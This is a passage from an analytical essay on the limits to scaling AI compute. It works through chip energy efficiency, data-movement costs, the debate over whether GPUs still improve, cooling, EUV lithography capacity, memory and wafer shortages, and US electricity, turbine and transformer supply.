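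Energy efficiency is improving steadily towards the ceiling, but slowly compared with the growth of AI. At the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, reports faster progress for whole racks of equipment. According to Mitchell's *AMD says AI energy efficiency rises fourfold by 2026* (2026), the company estimates a fourfold gain since 2024 and is aiming for 20-fold by 2030. The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so even an immediate 207-fold gain would cover less than four years of growth.

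The ceiling also depends on the type of chip. Ho and colleagues left out processors that compute in memory, processors that carry data as light, and reversible computing. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs from its outputs, so it erases nothing and Landauer's bound doesn't apply. It must also recover the electrical energy stored in its transistors and wires, which an ordinary chip turns into heat every time they discharge. Circuits that charge and discharge gradually can recover much of this energy. But they run more slowly, so the same output takes more of them, and they are very hard to build in digital CMOS. If engineers succeed, developers would pay for more silicon to save energy.

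### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Ho and colleagues counted mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Real chips also use a lot of energy to fetch numbers from further away.

A chip sends a bit along a wire by charging the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, charging one millimetre to one volt takes 0.2 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). *RPU* (2026), a design study for an inference chip, also uses 0.2 picojoules per bit per millimetre for moving data inside a memory chip. Moving a 4-bit number one millimetre therefore takes 0.8 picojoules, about 12 times the energy of a 4-bit operation on Rubin.

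Memory is much further away. *RPU* puts the energy needed to read HBM3e, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, at 3.44 picojoules per bit. Fetching a 4-bit parameter therefore takes about 14 picojoules, as much energy as 210 operations. If Rubin's newer memory uses the same energy per bit, reading it at full speed takes about 530 watts, nearly a quarter of the chip's power.

Fetching data has long taken more energy than doing arithmetic on it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) cites measurements on a much earlier generation of chips, in which arithmetic took at most 3.7 picojoules per operation and fetching 64 bits from ordinary memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. High-bandwidth memory has cut the fetch to between 250 and 450 picojoules. But smaller transistors keep reducing the energy needed for arithmetic, and they do much less to reduce the energy needed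 to send data along long wires. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that memory speed has also grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed.

Moving data takes the largest share of a language model's energy when the model generates text. To produce each token, the model reads its parameters and does only about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, stored in low-power memory that uses 20 picojoules per bit. Reading the parameters takes 2.24 joules per token, while the arithmetic would take about 0.01 joules on an H100. The paper treats the reading energy as a minimum that more efficient arithmetic cannot lower. That is right for a single user, but a server can read the parameters once to generate tokens for a hundred users, which cuts the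 reading energy to about 0.02 joules per token.

Sharing works only with enough users. Rubin can perform about 1,800 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, which holds two parameters, so it needs about 450 tokens in progress at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Each user's conversation also has its own stored data, which can't be shared with the others.

Designers can also save energy by shortening the distance data travels. The American company Cerebras makes a processor, the CS-3, out of an entire wafer. According to measurements in *The xPU-athalon* (2026), sending data 161 millimetres across it takes about 34,000 times less energy per byte than sending data between two H100s. This advantage applies only if the model fits on one wafer. The *RPU* study proposes a memory device that would use 2.4 times less energy per bit than HBM3e and cost 1.81 times as much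 per gigabyte. Moving data over a given wire takes energy, but how far the data travels depends partly on what the buyer will pay.

### Whether GPUs still improve

Dettmers bases his claim that GPUs have stopped improving on the difficulty of moving data. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) on a chip, but the speed would be useless because no memory could supply data fast enough. He thinks performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time improvement: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits built for the matrix multiplications that dominate AI), high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

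Dan Fu leads the Together AI team that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. According to Together AI's summary of his reply, state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that today's models are a lagging indicator because developers trained them on older hardware. He and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling*.

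The percentages measure model FLOPs utilization, which SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* defines as the operations a model logically requires divided by the most the chip could have performed in the same time. Measurements from 2026 are close to Fu's figure or somewhat above it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a job on 256 of Nvidia's GB200 chips that reached 26%, or 33% including calculations repeated to save memory. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) averaged 32.9% on clusters of up to 12,288 GPUs, with software that ran 13 to 14% faster than the best existing systems.

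Fu's numbers are right, but they don't refute Dettmers. Chips show low utilization when they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. SemiAnalysis explains that utilization is naturally low when a model writes text, because memory limits the speed. Better software can remove some of the waiting, and a 13% gain is useful, but it is far short of the tenfold improvement Fu has in mind.

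More of that could come from 4-bit training, which Fu also recommends. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit utilization against a chip's 16-bit peak, so it can exceed 100%. Rubin's 4-bit peak is nearly nine times its 16-bit peak, so going from 21% of the 16-bit peak to perfect use of the 4-bit peak would multiply output by about 40. No real training run will achieve all of that, but a quarter of it would be Fu's order of magnitude. Dettmers would point out that developers can make this gain only once, since numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

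Prices are a more direct test of the claim about 2018. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak speed by the length of its numbers in bits, so that switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress by itself. On this measure, performance per dollar of AI chip spending grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Blackwell GB300 in late 2025 gave about 3.6 times as much per dollar as an A100 did in 2023. The A100 already had Tensor Cores, 16-bit numbers and high-bandwidth memory, so these features can't explain the difference. The speeds come from specification sheets, and real workloads may gain less, but the increase doesn't fit a peak in 2018.

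The energy figures support Dettmers better. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin performs only about 1.2 times as many operations per joule as the H100 did four years earlier. Nearly all of its fourfold gain in speed comes from drawing more power. Its larger gains are in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, where Dettmers expects progress to end.

Nvidia agrees that peak arithmetic speed alone no longer limits AI work, and it designed Rubin around memory and communication. It announced up to 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, nearly three times Blackwell's, although its current specifications list 19.2. Nvidia says the cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on both generations and got ten times as many tokens per megawatt from Rubin. CoreWeave is an Nvidia partner, and one benchmark may overstate the new chip's advantage, but faster arithmetic can't account for a tenfold gain.

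The wider market shows a similar trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents. Dettmers identified the right constraint, but he underestimated how much manufacturers could still do about it. He gave rack-level gains until 2026 or 2027, so his forecast has not yet been fully tested.

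### Removing the heat

A chip's heat comes from a small area. The H100 draws 700 watts on a die (the piece of silicon) of 814 square millimetres, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. A two-kilowatt kitchen hotplate 20 centimetres across gives off about 0.06 watts per square millimetre. Rubin has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print, according to the analyst Peddie in *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*. If each is about the size of the H100's, Rubin draws 1.4 watts per square millimetre. These figures slightly overstate the heat from the dies, because some of the power goes to the memory beside them.

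Removing this much heat with air is difficult. If the coolant warms by 10 °C, a Rubin chip needs about 200 litres of air a second, or about 3.3 litres of water a minute. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server maker, puts a rack of 72 Rubin chips at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts. Cooling that rack with air would take about 17 cubic metres a second, so manufacturers pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips instead. A new generation of chips can need only small changes to the cooling. When Nvidia planned for 1.8 kilowatts per chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* judged that the existing rack could cool Rubin with minor changes.

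The liquid then has to lose its heat outdoors. Many data centres do this by evaporating water, which absorbs about 2.4 million joules per litre. Removing a megawatt of heat for a year by evaporation alone takes about 13 million litres, or 3.4 million US gallons. Rubin's cooling liquid can enter the rack at 45 °C. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so fans and radiators can cool the liquid in a closed loop, without refrigeration or evaporation. Nvidia says this saves millions of gallons per megawatt a year, which agrees with the calculation. According to Energy Magazine (2026), the company expects a full move to liquid cooling to cut water use 300-fold compared with air-cooled systems. An operator short of water can usually use less of it by paying for the extra radiators and fans that dry cooling needs.

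Physics does limit how much heat a chip can give off per square millimetre. At 1.4 watts per square millimetre, the temperature drops by about 8 °C just across the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. At ten times that density the drop would be about 80 °C, and with coolant at 45 °C the transistors would be well above the 100 °C that processors normally tolerate. Engineers could thin the silicon, use colder liquid or spread the circuits out. Spreading them out lengthens the wires, so moving data takes more energy.

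None of this caps the total heat that data centres can give off, at least at their present scale, because a second building can have its own pumps and radiators that work as well as the first's. Cooling adds to the cost of running more chips worldwide and sometimes causes delays. It can also be limited by permission, where a district refuses an operator's request for water.

### More chips instead of better ones

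Likewise, if no chip ever used less energy per operation than Rubin, developers could still buy more Rubins. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled, so the increase in the number of chips contributed more to the growth than the improvement in each chip.

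Chips could also become cheaper without using less energy per operation. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If the chip's price fell towards zero, the combined cost would fall about 11-fold. The price won't fall that far, but manufacturers learn to waste less material, and competition can reduce Nvidia's current wide margins.

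Money can buy some efficiency. A chip uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly at a lower voltage, so an operator can buy more chips and run each below full power. Peddie reports Nvidia's claim that this and other power controls allow up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, with little effect on the work.

Ho and colleagues point out that the limit on energy efficiency eventually restricts what a fixed budget can buy, however cheap the hardware becomes. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity pays for about 5 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations on an H100 and would pay for about 10²² at the efficiency ceiling they estimate. A billion dollars of electricity would then pay for about 10³¹ operations, more than a million times the number needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

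Long before that, slower gains in efficiency would increase the need for power. If compute grows fourfold in a year while chips become 40% more efficient, the power to run it has to grow about 2.9-fold, or fourfold if efficiency doesn't improve.

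## Lithography: how small transistors can get and how many machines can be built

Buying more chips works only if factories can make them. The case for a hard limit on chipmaking rests mostly on lithography, and it often conflates two problems. Physics limits how fine a pattern light can print, while the number of chips the world can print depends on how many EUV machines ASML and its suppliers can build.

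### How fine a pattern light can print

Light spreads out as it passes through an opening, so no lens or mirror can focus it to a perfect point, and two lines that lie too close together blur into one. The Rayleigh formula gives the narrowest line, w, that a machine can print in a dense pattern of equal lines and spaces:

w = k₁ × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the design of the stencil (the mask) and the angle of the lighting. Engineers have spent decades lowering k₁, but for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25.

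The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line at k₁ = 0.25 | Narrowest line in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | about 38 nm |
| Standard (low-NA) EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | about 13 nm |
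| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | about 8 nm |

EUV machines work in a vacuum, where the numerical aperture can never exceed 1, so their 13.5-nanometre light can't print lines narrower than about 3.4 nanometres in one exposure, however good the optics. High-NA machines are already within a factor of two of this limit.

Finer printing also gets harder well before that point. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture, so a High-NA machine has only about a third of the standard machine's depth of focus and needs a flatter wafer. Light also arrives as separate photons, and random variation in their number roughens the edges of the lines. A square half as wide catches a quarter of the photons, so to keep the variation as small as before, the machine has to deliver four times as much light to each part of the wafer, which makes every exposure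 slower with the same light source.

### What "3 nanometres" measures

On a 3-nanometre chip, transistor gates repeat roughly every 48 nanometres and the most closely spaced wires roughly every 23. That 23 nanometres includes a wire and the space beside it, each about 11.5 nanometres wide, which is slightly finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure.

Chipmakers get past the Rayleigh limit by multiple patterning. For example, they can print every second line and then print the lines in between with another exposure. The limit applies to a single exposure rather than the finished chip, so a manufacturer can make finer patterns by using more machine time. Every extra exposure also adds etching and cleaning steps, and another chance to misalign the pattern.

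Electron tunnelling also limits how small a transistor can get. When a gate is only a few nanometres long, electrons tunnel through the barrier that should stop them, and the transistor leaks current even when it is off. Five nanometres of silicon is only about 20 atoms, so there is little room to shrink further. Designers have responded by changing the transistor's shape. In the 2-nanometre generation, the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon on all sides. Manufacturers later plan to stack the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit on top of each other, which fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing but takes more manufacturing steps.

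Designers can also join several dies, or chiplets, in one package. A lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits the size of one die but not of the package. Nvidia plans to increase the number of dies from two in Rubin to four in its successor, Rubin Ultra. Tesla's Dojo put 25 chips on a package the size of a wafer, but had no room for high-bandwidth memory. Communication between dies is slower than within one. Patel estimates that data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks.

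High-NA machines are now entering production. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses them for some layers of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors, with yields matching those of standard machines. *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview, puts the start of high-volume use at 2028 for Samsung and about 2030 for TSMC.

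TSMC's delay in adopting High-NA machines is partly about cost. In Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst raised TSMC's complaint that the machines are too expensive and suggested that several passes on a standard machine might cost about the same. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, replied that High-NA will become the cheaper method once it matures. Since the main manufacturer of AI chips can wait until 2030 for the finest printing available, resolution is unlikely to hold AI back this decade.

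### Inside an EUV machine

To make EUV light, the machine drops tiny beads of molten tin through a vacuum and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third heats it until it gives off light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off curved mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30% of the light at each bounce, so less than 3% is left after ten bounces.

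The mask is also a mirror. It sweeps in one direction while the wafer sweeps in the other, each accelerating at about nine times the force of gravity. The machine exposes one field, then steps to the next, dozens of times per wafer. Each new layer must line up with the layers below to within about three nanometres, so the moving parts must be accurate to less than one.

Patel divides the machine into four main parts. The light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe. The German company Zeiss makes about 18 mirrors for each machine, so 65 machines a year need nearly 1,200, more than a small workshop could make but not enough for mass production. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialized people at Zeiss do this work, and counts more than 10,000 suppliers in the whole supply chain. ASML assembles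 and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and flies it to the customer, where engineers spend months reassembling it.

Patel also blames forecasts. AI developers know how many chips they want, but Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and its suppliers for fewer still, because past busts have made them cautious. If four companies in a row each plan for 90% of what their customer asks for, the last one plans for 66% of the original demand. Patel describes no physical limit here, but training people and building up suppliers takes years.

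### From machines to gigawatts

Patel's estimate of how many EUV machines AI needs starts from the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers:

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The 5-nanometre and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

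75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per gigawatt

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of AI chips made per year. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines, and his forecast of ASML's output brings the total to about 700 by the end of 2030. If all 700 were used only for AI chips, they could make enough for about 200 gigawatts a year.

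This limit is ten times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of it. But Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each need about as much as OpenAI. Together these plans would exceed the 200-gigawatt limit, even if chipmakers stopped making chips for phones.

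The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. The table changes one at a time, without rounding 3.4 up to 3.5.

| Assumption | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 3.4 | about 210 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 1.7 | about 410 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 1.1 | about 630 |
| AI gets half the machines | 3.4 | about 100 |
| AI gets a quarter of the machines | 3.4 | about 50 |
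| Memory wafers need 8 passes each | 4.4 | about 160 |
| Memory wafers need half as many passes | 2.7 | about 260 |

Throughput makes the largest difference. In *ASML Holding NV*, finance chief Roger Dassen gives 230 wafers an hour for today's machines and 260 for a model due in 2027, at least three times Patel's 75. Patel says he ignored speed improvements to keep the calculation simple. Many machines in use are also older and slower, and ASML rates its machines at a fixed dose of light, while chipmakers often need a higher dose for their finest layers. It is unclear how much of the gap each factor explains, but 230 is probably too high for the whole fleet, and 75 may be too low for new machines.

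The number of EUV passes that memory will need is also uncertain. If the 6,000 wafers from the 5-nanometre process need at most 20 passes each, the 170,000 memory wafers account for nearly 800,000 passes, or just under five each. Memory makers are increasing the number of EUV passes per wafer because each can replace several DUV passes. But they also hope to stack memory cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would store far more data per pass.

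The number of passes also depends on how chip designers use the process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process was too expensive for the density it offered. Its successor has slightly looser patterns and far fewer EUV layers, and many more customers adopted it.

A gigawatt is an awkward unit for this limit because EUV machines limit the area of chips that can be made, not the power those chips draw. Suppose a new chip does the same work as Rubin on the same area of silicon but draws half the power. A gigawatt would then hold twice as many chips and need seven machines, so 700 machines could supply only 100 gigawatts a year. Yet those chips would provide as much compute as the Rubin chips the same machines could make, and use half the electricity.

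### Why a higher price adds few machines at first

Making enough chips in a year to fill a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data centre takes $1.2 billion of lithography machines. Each machine supports roughly $14 billion of data centres a year, and it lasts for many years. If ASML doubled its prices and chipmakers recovered the whole increase from a single year's chips, a gigawatt would cost only 2.4% more, which AI companies would gladly pay.

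Patel imagines a trader who offers ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then resells that right when chipmakers become desperate. The trader might make a fortune, but the number of machines would stay the same unless the offer led ASML to expand. ASML has now agreed on new "value-based" prices with its main customers, which Dassen expects to show partly in the 2027 results and fully from 2028.

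### The supposed ceiling of 50 machines a year

ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make about 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. Some versions of the argument treat 50 EUV machines a year as an absolute ceiling, which is close to what ASML shipped in 2025. Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026) gives 48 for that year, which probably includes a few High-NA machines.

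| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 43 | shipped (inferred from ASML's growth figure) |
| 2026 | about 65 | expected shipments |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | under study in July, and ASML now wants more |

Under this plan, ASML would build a little over 100 machines a year by 2028, the output Patel forecast for the end of the decade.

Demand has grown even faster. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet's October statement that planned supply for both years "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". ASML is therefore looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity beyond the second 30%, and some customers have asked to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, reports the investment bank TD Cowen's estimate that TSMC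 will get 38 EUV machines in 2027 but wants about 45.

Much of the extra output comes from building machines faster in the same space. According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand outstrips*, a machine used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's clean rooms, and the company is trying to reduce this to 15 or 16. It is shortening its tests and giving production some of the space that research used. If the number of machines under construction stays the same, this reduction would raise yearly output by 38 to 47%. The two planned increases of 30% compound to 69%, so the shorter build time could provide more than half of the growth. Fouquet told analysts in July that both increases fit within ASML's existing buildings.

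The machines are also improving. According to Benzinga's transcript, Dassen said that shipping 30% more machines in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments do, because ASML will no longer sell its slowest model. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own. Many are mainly software, according to ASML (2026), so installing them takes little machine time and raises output immediately. ASML's income from service and upgrades should grow by about 50% in 2026. If a chipmaker has to wait more than a year for a new machine, an upgrade is one of the few ways it can buy more capacity quickly.

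ASML may not ship as many machines in 2028 as it plans to have capacity for. Evertiq reported an earlier plan for a yearly capacity of 90 EUV machines by 2025 or 2026, well above what ASML has shipped. Weak orders may explain that shortfall better than any inability to build, since memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories.

Even if ASML succeeds, the total number of machines will grow slowly. Suppose chipmakers started 2026 with 275 machines, and ASML ships 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028. There would be about 755 machines at the end of 2030, enough for 216 gigawatts a year at Patel's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt. If output kept growing by 30% a year after 2028, there would be about 860, enough for 246 gigawatts a year. An expansion that starts now therefore matters more in the 2030s than before 2030. EUV supply can respond to demand much more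 than a ceiling of 50 would allow, but not within a year.

### The shortages of 2026

Chiam and colleagues identified 3-nanometre wafers from TSMC as one of the largest constraints on AI chips in 2026. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Meta were all moving their AI chips to 3 nanometres at about the same time, but TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their official capacity in the second half of 2026, and to shift some steps to other factories. The number of EUV machines was not yet the tightest limit, and more machines would not have helped at once because TSMC had no clean-room space for them. According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more wafers and could get perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026.

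Memory makers had also run out of clean rooms. The factories they began after prices rose will not be ready for equipment until late 2027 or 2028. Patel estimates that about 30% of the large technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 goes to memory.

Higher prices also gave memory makers less reason to favor AI companies. They had shifted production to AI because it earned them more, but by March 2026, margins on ordinary memory had caught up with those on existing high-bandwidth contracts and in some cases passed them. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more to get manufacturers to switch more wafers to AI.

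ASML's results suggest that manufacturers are responding. The company expects its sales for memory to grow by more than 75% in 2026, and its sales for advanced processors by more than 25%. But in October, Fouquet said ASML's customers expect to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

### Taking wafers from phones and computers

Until new factories open, AI companies can outbid other buyers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, while phones use about 437,000. Giving a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips, provided that memory and packaging were available. At 55,000 wafers a gigawatt, that is about 2 gigawatts, and taking every phone wafer would yield about 8 gigawatts. This would be a useful addition in a year when America adds 20 gigawatts, but AI companies can take the wafers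 only once, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will already take 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2027.

Lower sales of phones and computers also free up memory. Patel's firm expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Chiam and colleagues, in work published by the same firm in the same month, estimated a decline of only 10 to 15% in consumer devices. A 10% fall would free memory equal to about 3% of world demand, which they considered too little to change the market. A 25% fall would free 7%, or nearly 80% as many bits as all the high-bandwidth memory that AI needed that year.

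That comparison overstates the gain, because high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit. The same wafers would supply only about 20 to 27% of the year's demand for it.

AI chips could avoid this penalty by using ordinary memory, but they would lose most of their speed. Memory connects along the chip's edge, where space is limited. Patel calculates that one stack of the latest high-bandwidth memory delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 millimetres of edge. Ordinary memory in the same space delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, about 20 to 40 times less. A developer could still run models slowly this way for customers who don't mind waiting, but Patel doubts that many customers would want this, because the most valuable work is usually urgent.

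### Going back to older factories

Older factories offer another way to make chips without EUV. Manufacturers can make 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines and multiple patterning, as China does now because it can't buy EUV machines. Patel's interviewer suggested that TSMC's 7-nanometre factories might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts if they have about as much capacity as its 3-nanometre ones.

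The A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, shows how much more energy this would take. It draws 400 watts to perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 1.3 picojoules each, 2.2 times as much as Rubin. An AI company with plenty of power and no access to new chips might accept that. In 4-bit arithmetic the A100 uses about 19 times as much energy as Rubin, partly because it has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers. A new 7-nanometre design could include them.

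Patel objects that arithmetic speed makes older chips look better than they are. When large models run across many chips at 100 tokens a second, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs about 20 times better than Hopper, the generation of the H100, although its peak speed is only two or three times higher. Chips with fewer transistors have to pass more data between them, which is slow. But Blackwell and Hopper are made with nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of the difference must come from better design and networking. A new 7-nanometre chip could copy some of these improvements. Patel accepts this, though he thinks other improvements need the denser process. He considers a return to 7 nanometres unlikely but possible, if compute becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and power.

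The supply of DUV machines is growing too. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion DUV machines from 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028, according to Morningstar's *ASML Earnings*. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make its own DUV machines, perhaps 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines but not yet be able to mass-produce them.

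## Electricity supply: turbines, grids and what AI companies will pay

Opinions differ on how hard it is for AI developers to power their chips. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Patel expects chipmaking to be the tighter limit and thinks American companies will find the power, though at a higher price.

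### Present and projected demand

The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which is about the peak demand of New York State. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, forecast an increase in the United States from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 by 2030. Epoch AI's summary of that work puts the worldwide figure at more than 100 gigawatts.

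The American starting point now looks too low. Epoch AI assumes that half of the 30 gigawatts was in the United States, which would put the country at about 15 at the end of 2025. Adding the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected in 2026 would bring the total to 35, and at that pace it would pass 50 in 2027. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects 100 gigawatts for 2030 if the trend continues, compared with the average of 120 that American industry used in 2025.

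Even 100 gigawatts is only about a tenth of US peak generating capacity, as Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) points out. Adding it over four or five years would mean growth of 2 to 3% a year, a rate the United States last reached in the 1980s. From the 1950s to the 1970s, while households were buying refrigerators and air conditioners, electricity use grew by 5% a year or more. The total amount of energy is therefore not the limit for the next few years, but it could become one later. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) extends the growth in EPRI's forecast to 500 gigawatts by 2035, which would take more electricity than all American customers buy today.

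The power plants have to be larger than the chips' demand suggests. Patel adds 20 to 30% for cooling and electrical losses. Grid operators also like to have about 20% spare capacity, and they count on turbines for only about 90% of their rated output. For 20 gigawatts of AI capacity, that gives:

20 × 1.25 × 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ 33 gigawatts of power plants

Demand is also concentrated. The Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 3 had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, a tiny fraction of American supply but 5% of the local utility's peak demand. EPRI expects the largest training runs to need more than 4 gigawatts each by 2030.

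### Waits for turbines, transformers and connections

Developers that generate their own power mostly burn natural gas. The most efficient gas plants, called combined-cycle plants, use a turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy make most of the large turbines. In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Its backlog had grown to 116 gigawatts, from 100 gigawatts three months earlier.

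Turbine production is growing, but orders are growing much faster. GE Vernova planned to build 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028, so its backlog is about five years of production. If the company built 5 gigawatts in the quarter while the backlog rose by 16, customers ordered about 21, four times as much as it could make. Siemens plans to increase production from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to more than 30 by 2028.

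The power then has to pass through transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it for the equipment at the other end. Before the pandemic, a large transformer took 7 to 14 months to arrive, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). Power Magazine reports that a Wood Mackenzie survey for the second quarter of 2025 found an average wait of 128 weeks, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) give a figure of up to four years for high-capacity units, and Horton gives five or more. These longer waits probably describe the slowest orders, since other 2026 reports put the typical wait at a little over two years.

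Only part of the extra money spent on transformers has gone into making more of them. The price of a power transformer has risen by 77% since 2019, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that suppliers' margins on them had quadrupled, so some of the increase became profit. Manufacturers are also wary of expanding because they remember the last boom. Americans added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand dried up. According to Horton, ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff.

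*JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes a study in which Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University forecast that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 if demand stays high. Data centres could account for two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment. If demand grows only modestly, there will be enough transformers. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the highest premium. A 15% shortage therefore need not slow AI much, because a developer spending $50 billion on a gigawatt can outbid a small-town utility. The utility would then have to wait, since the higher bid does not increase the supply of transformers.

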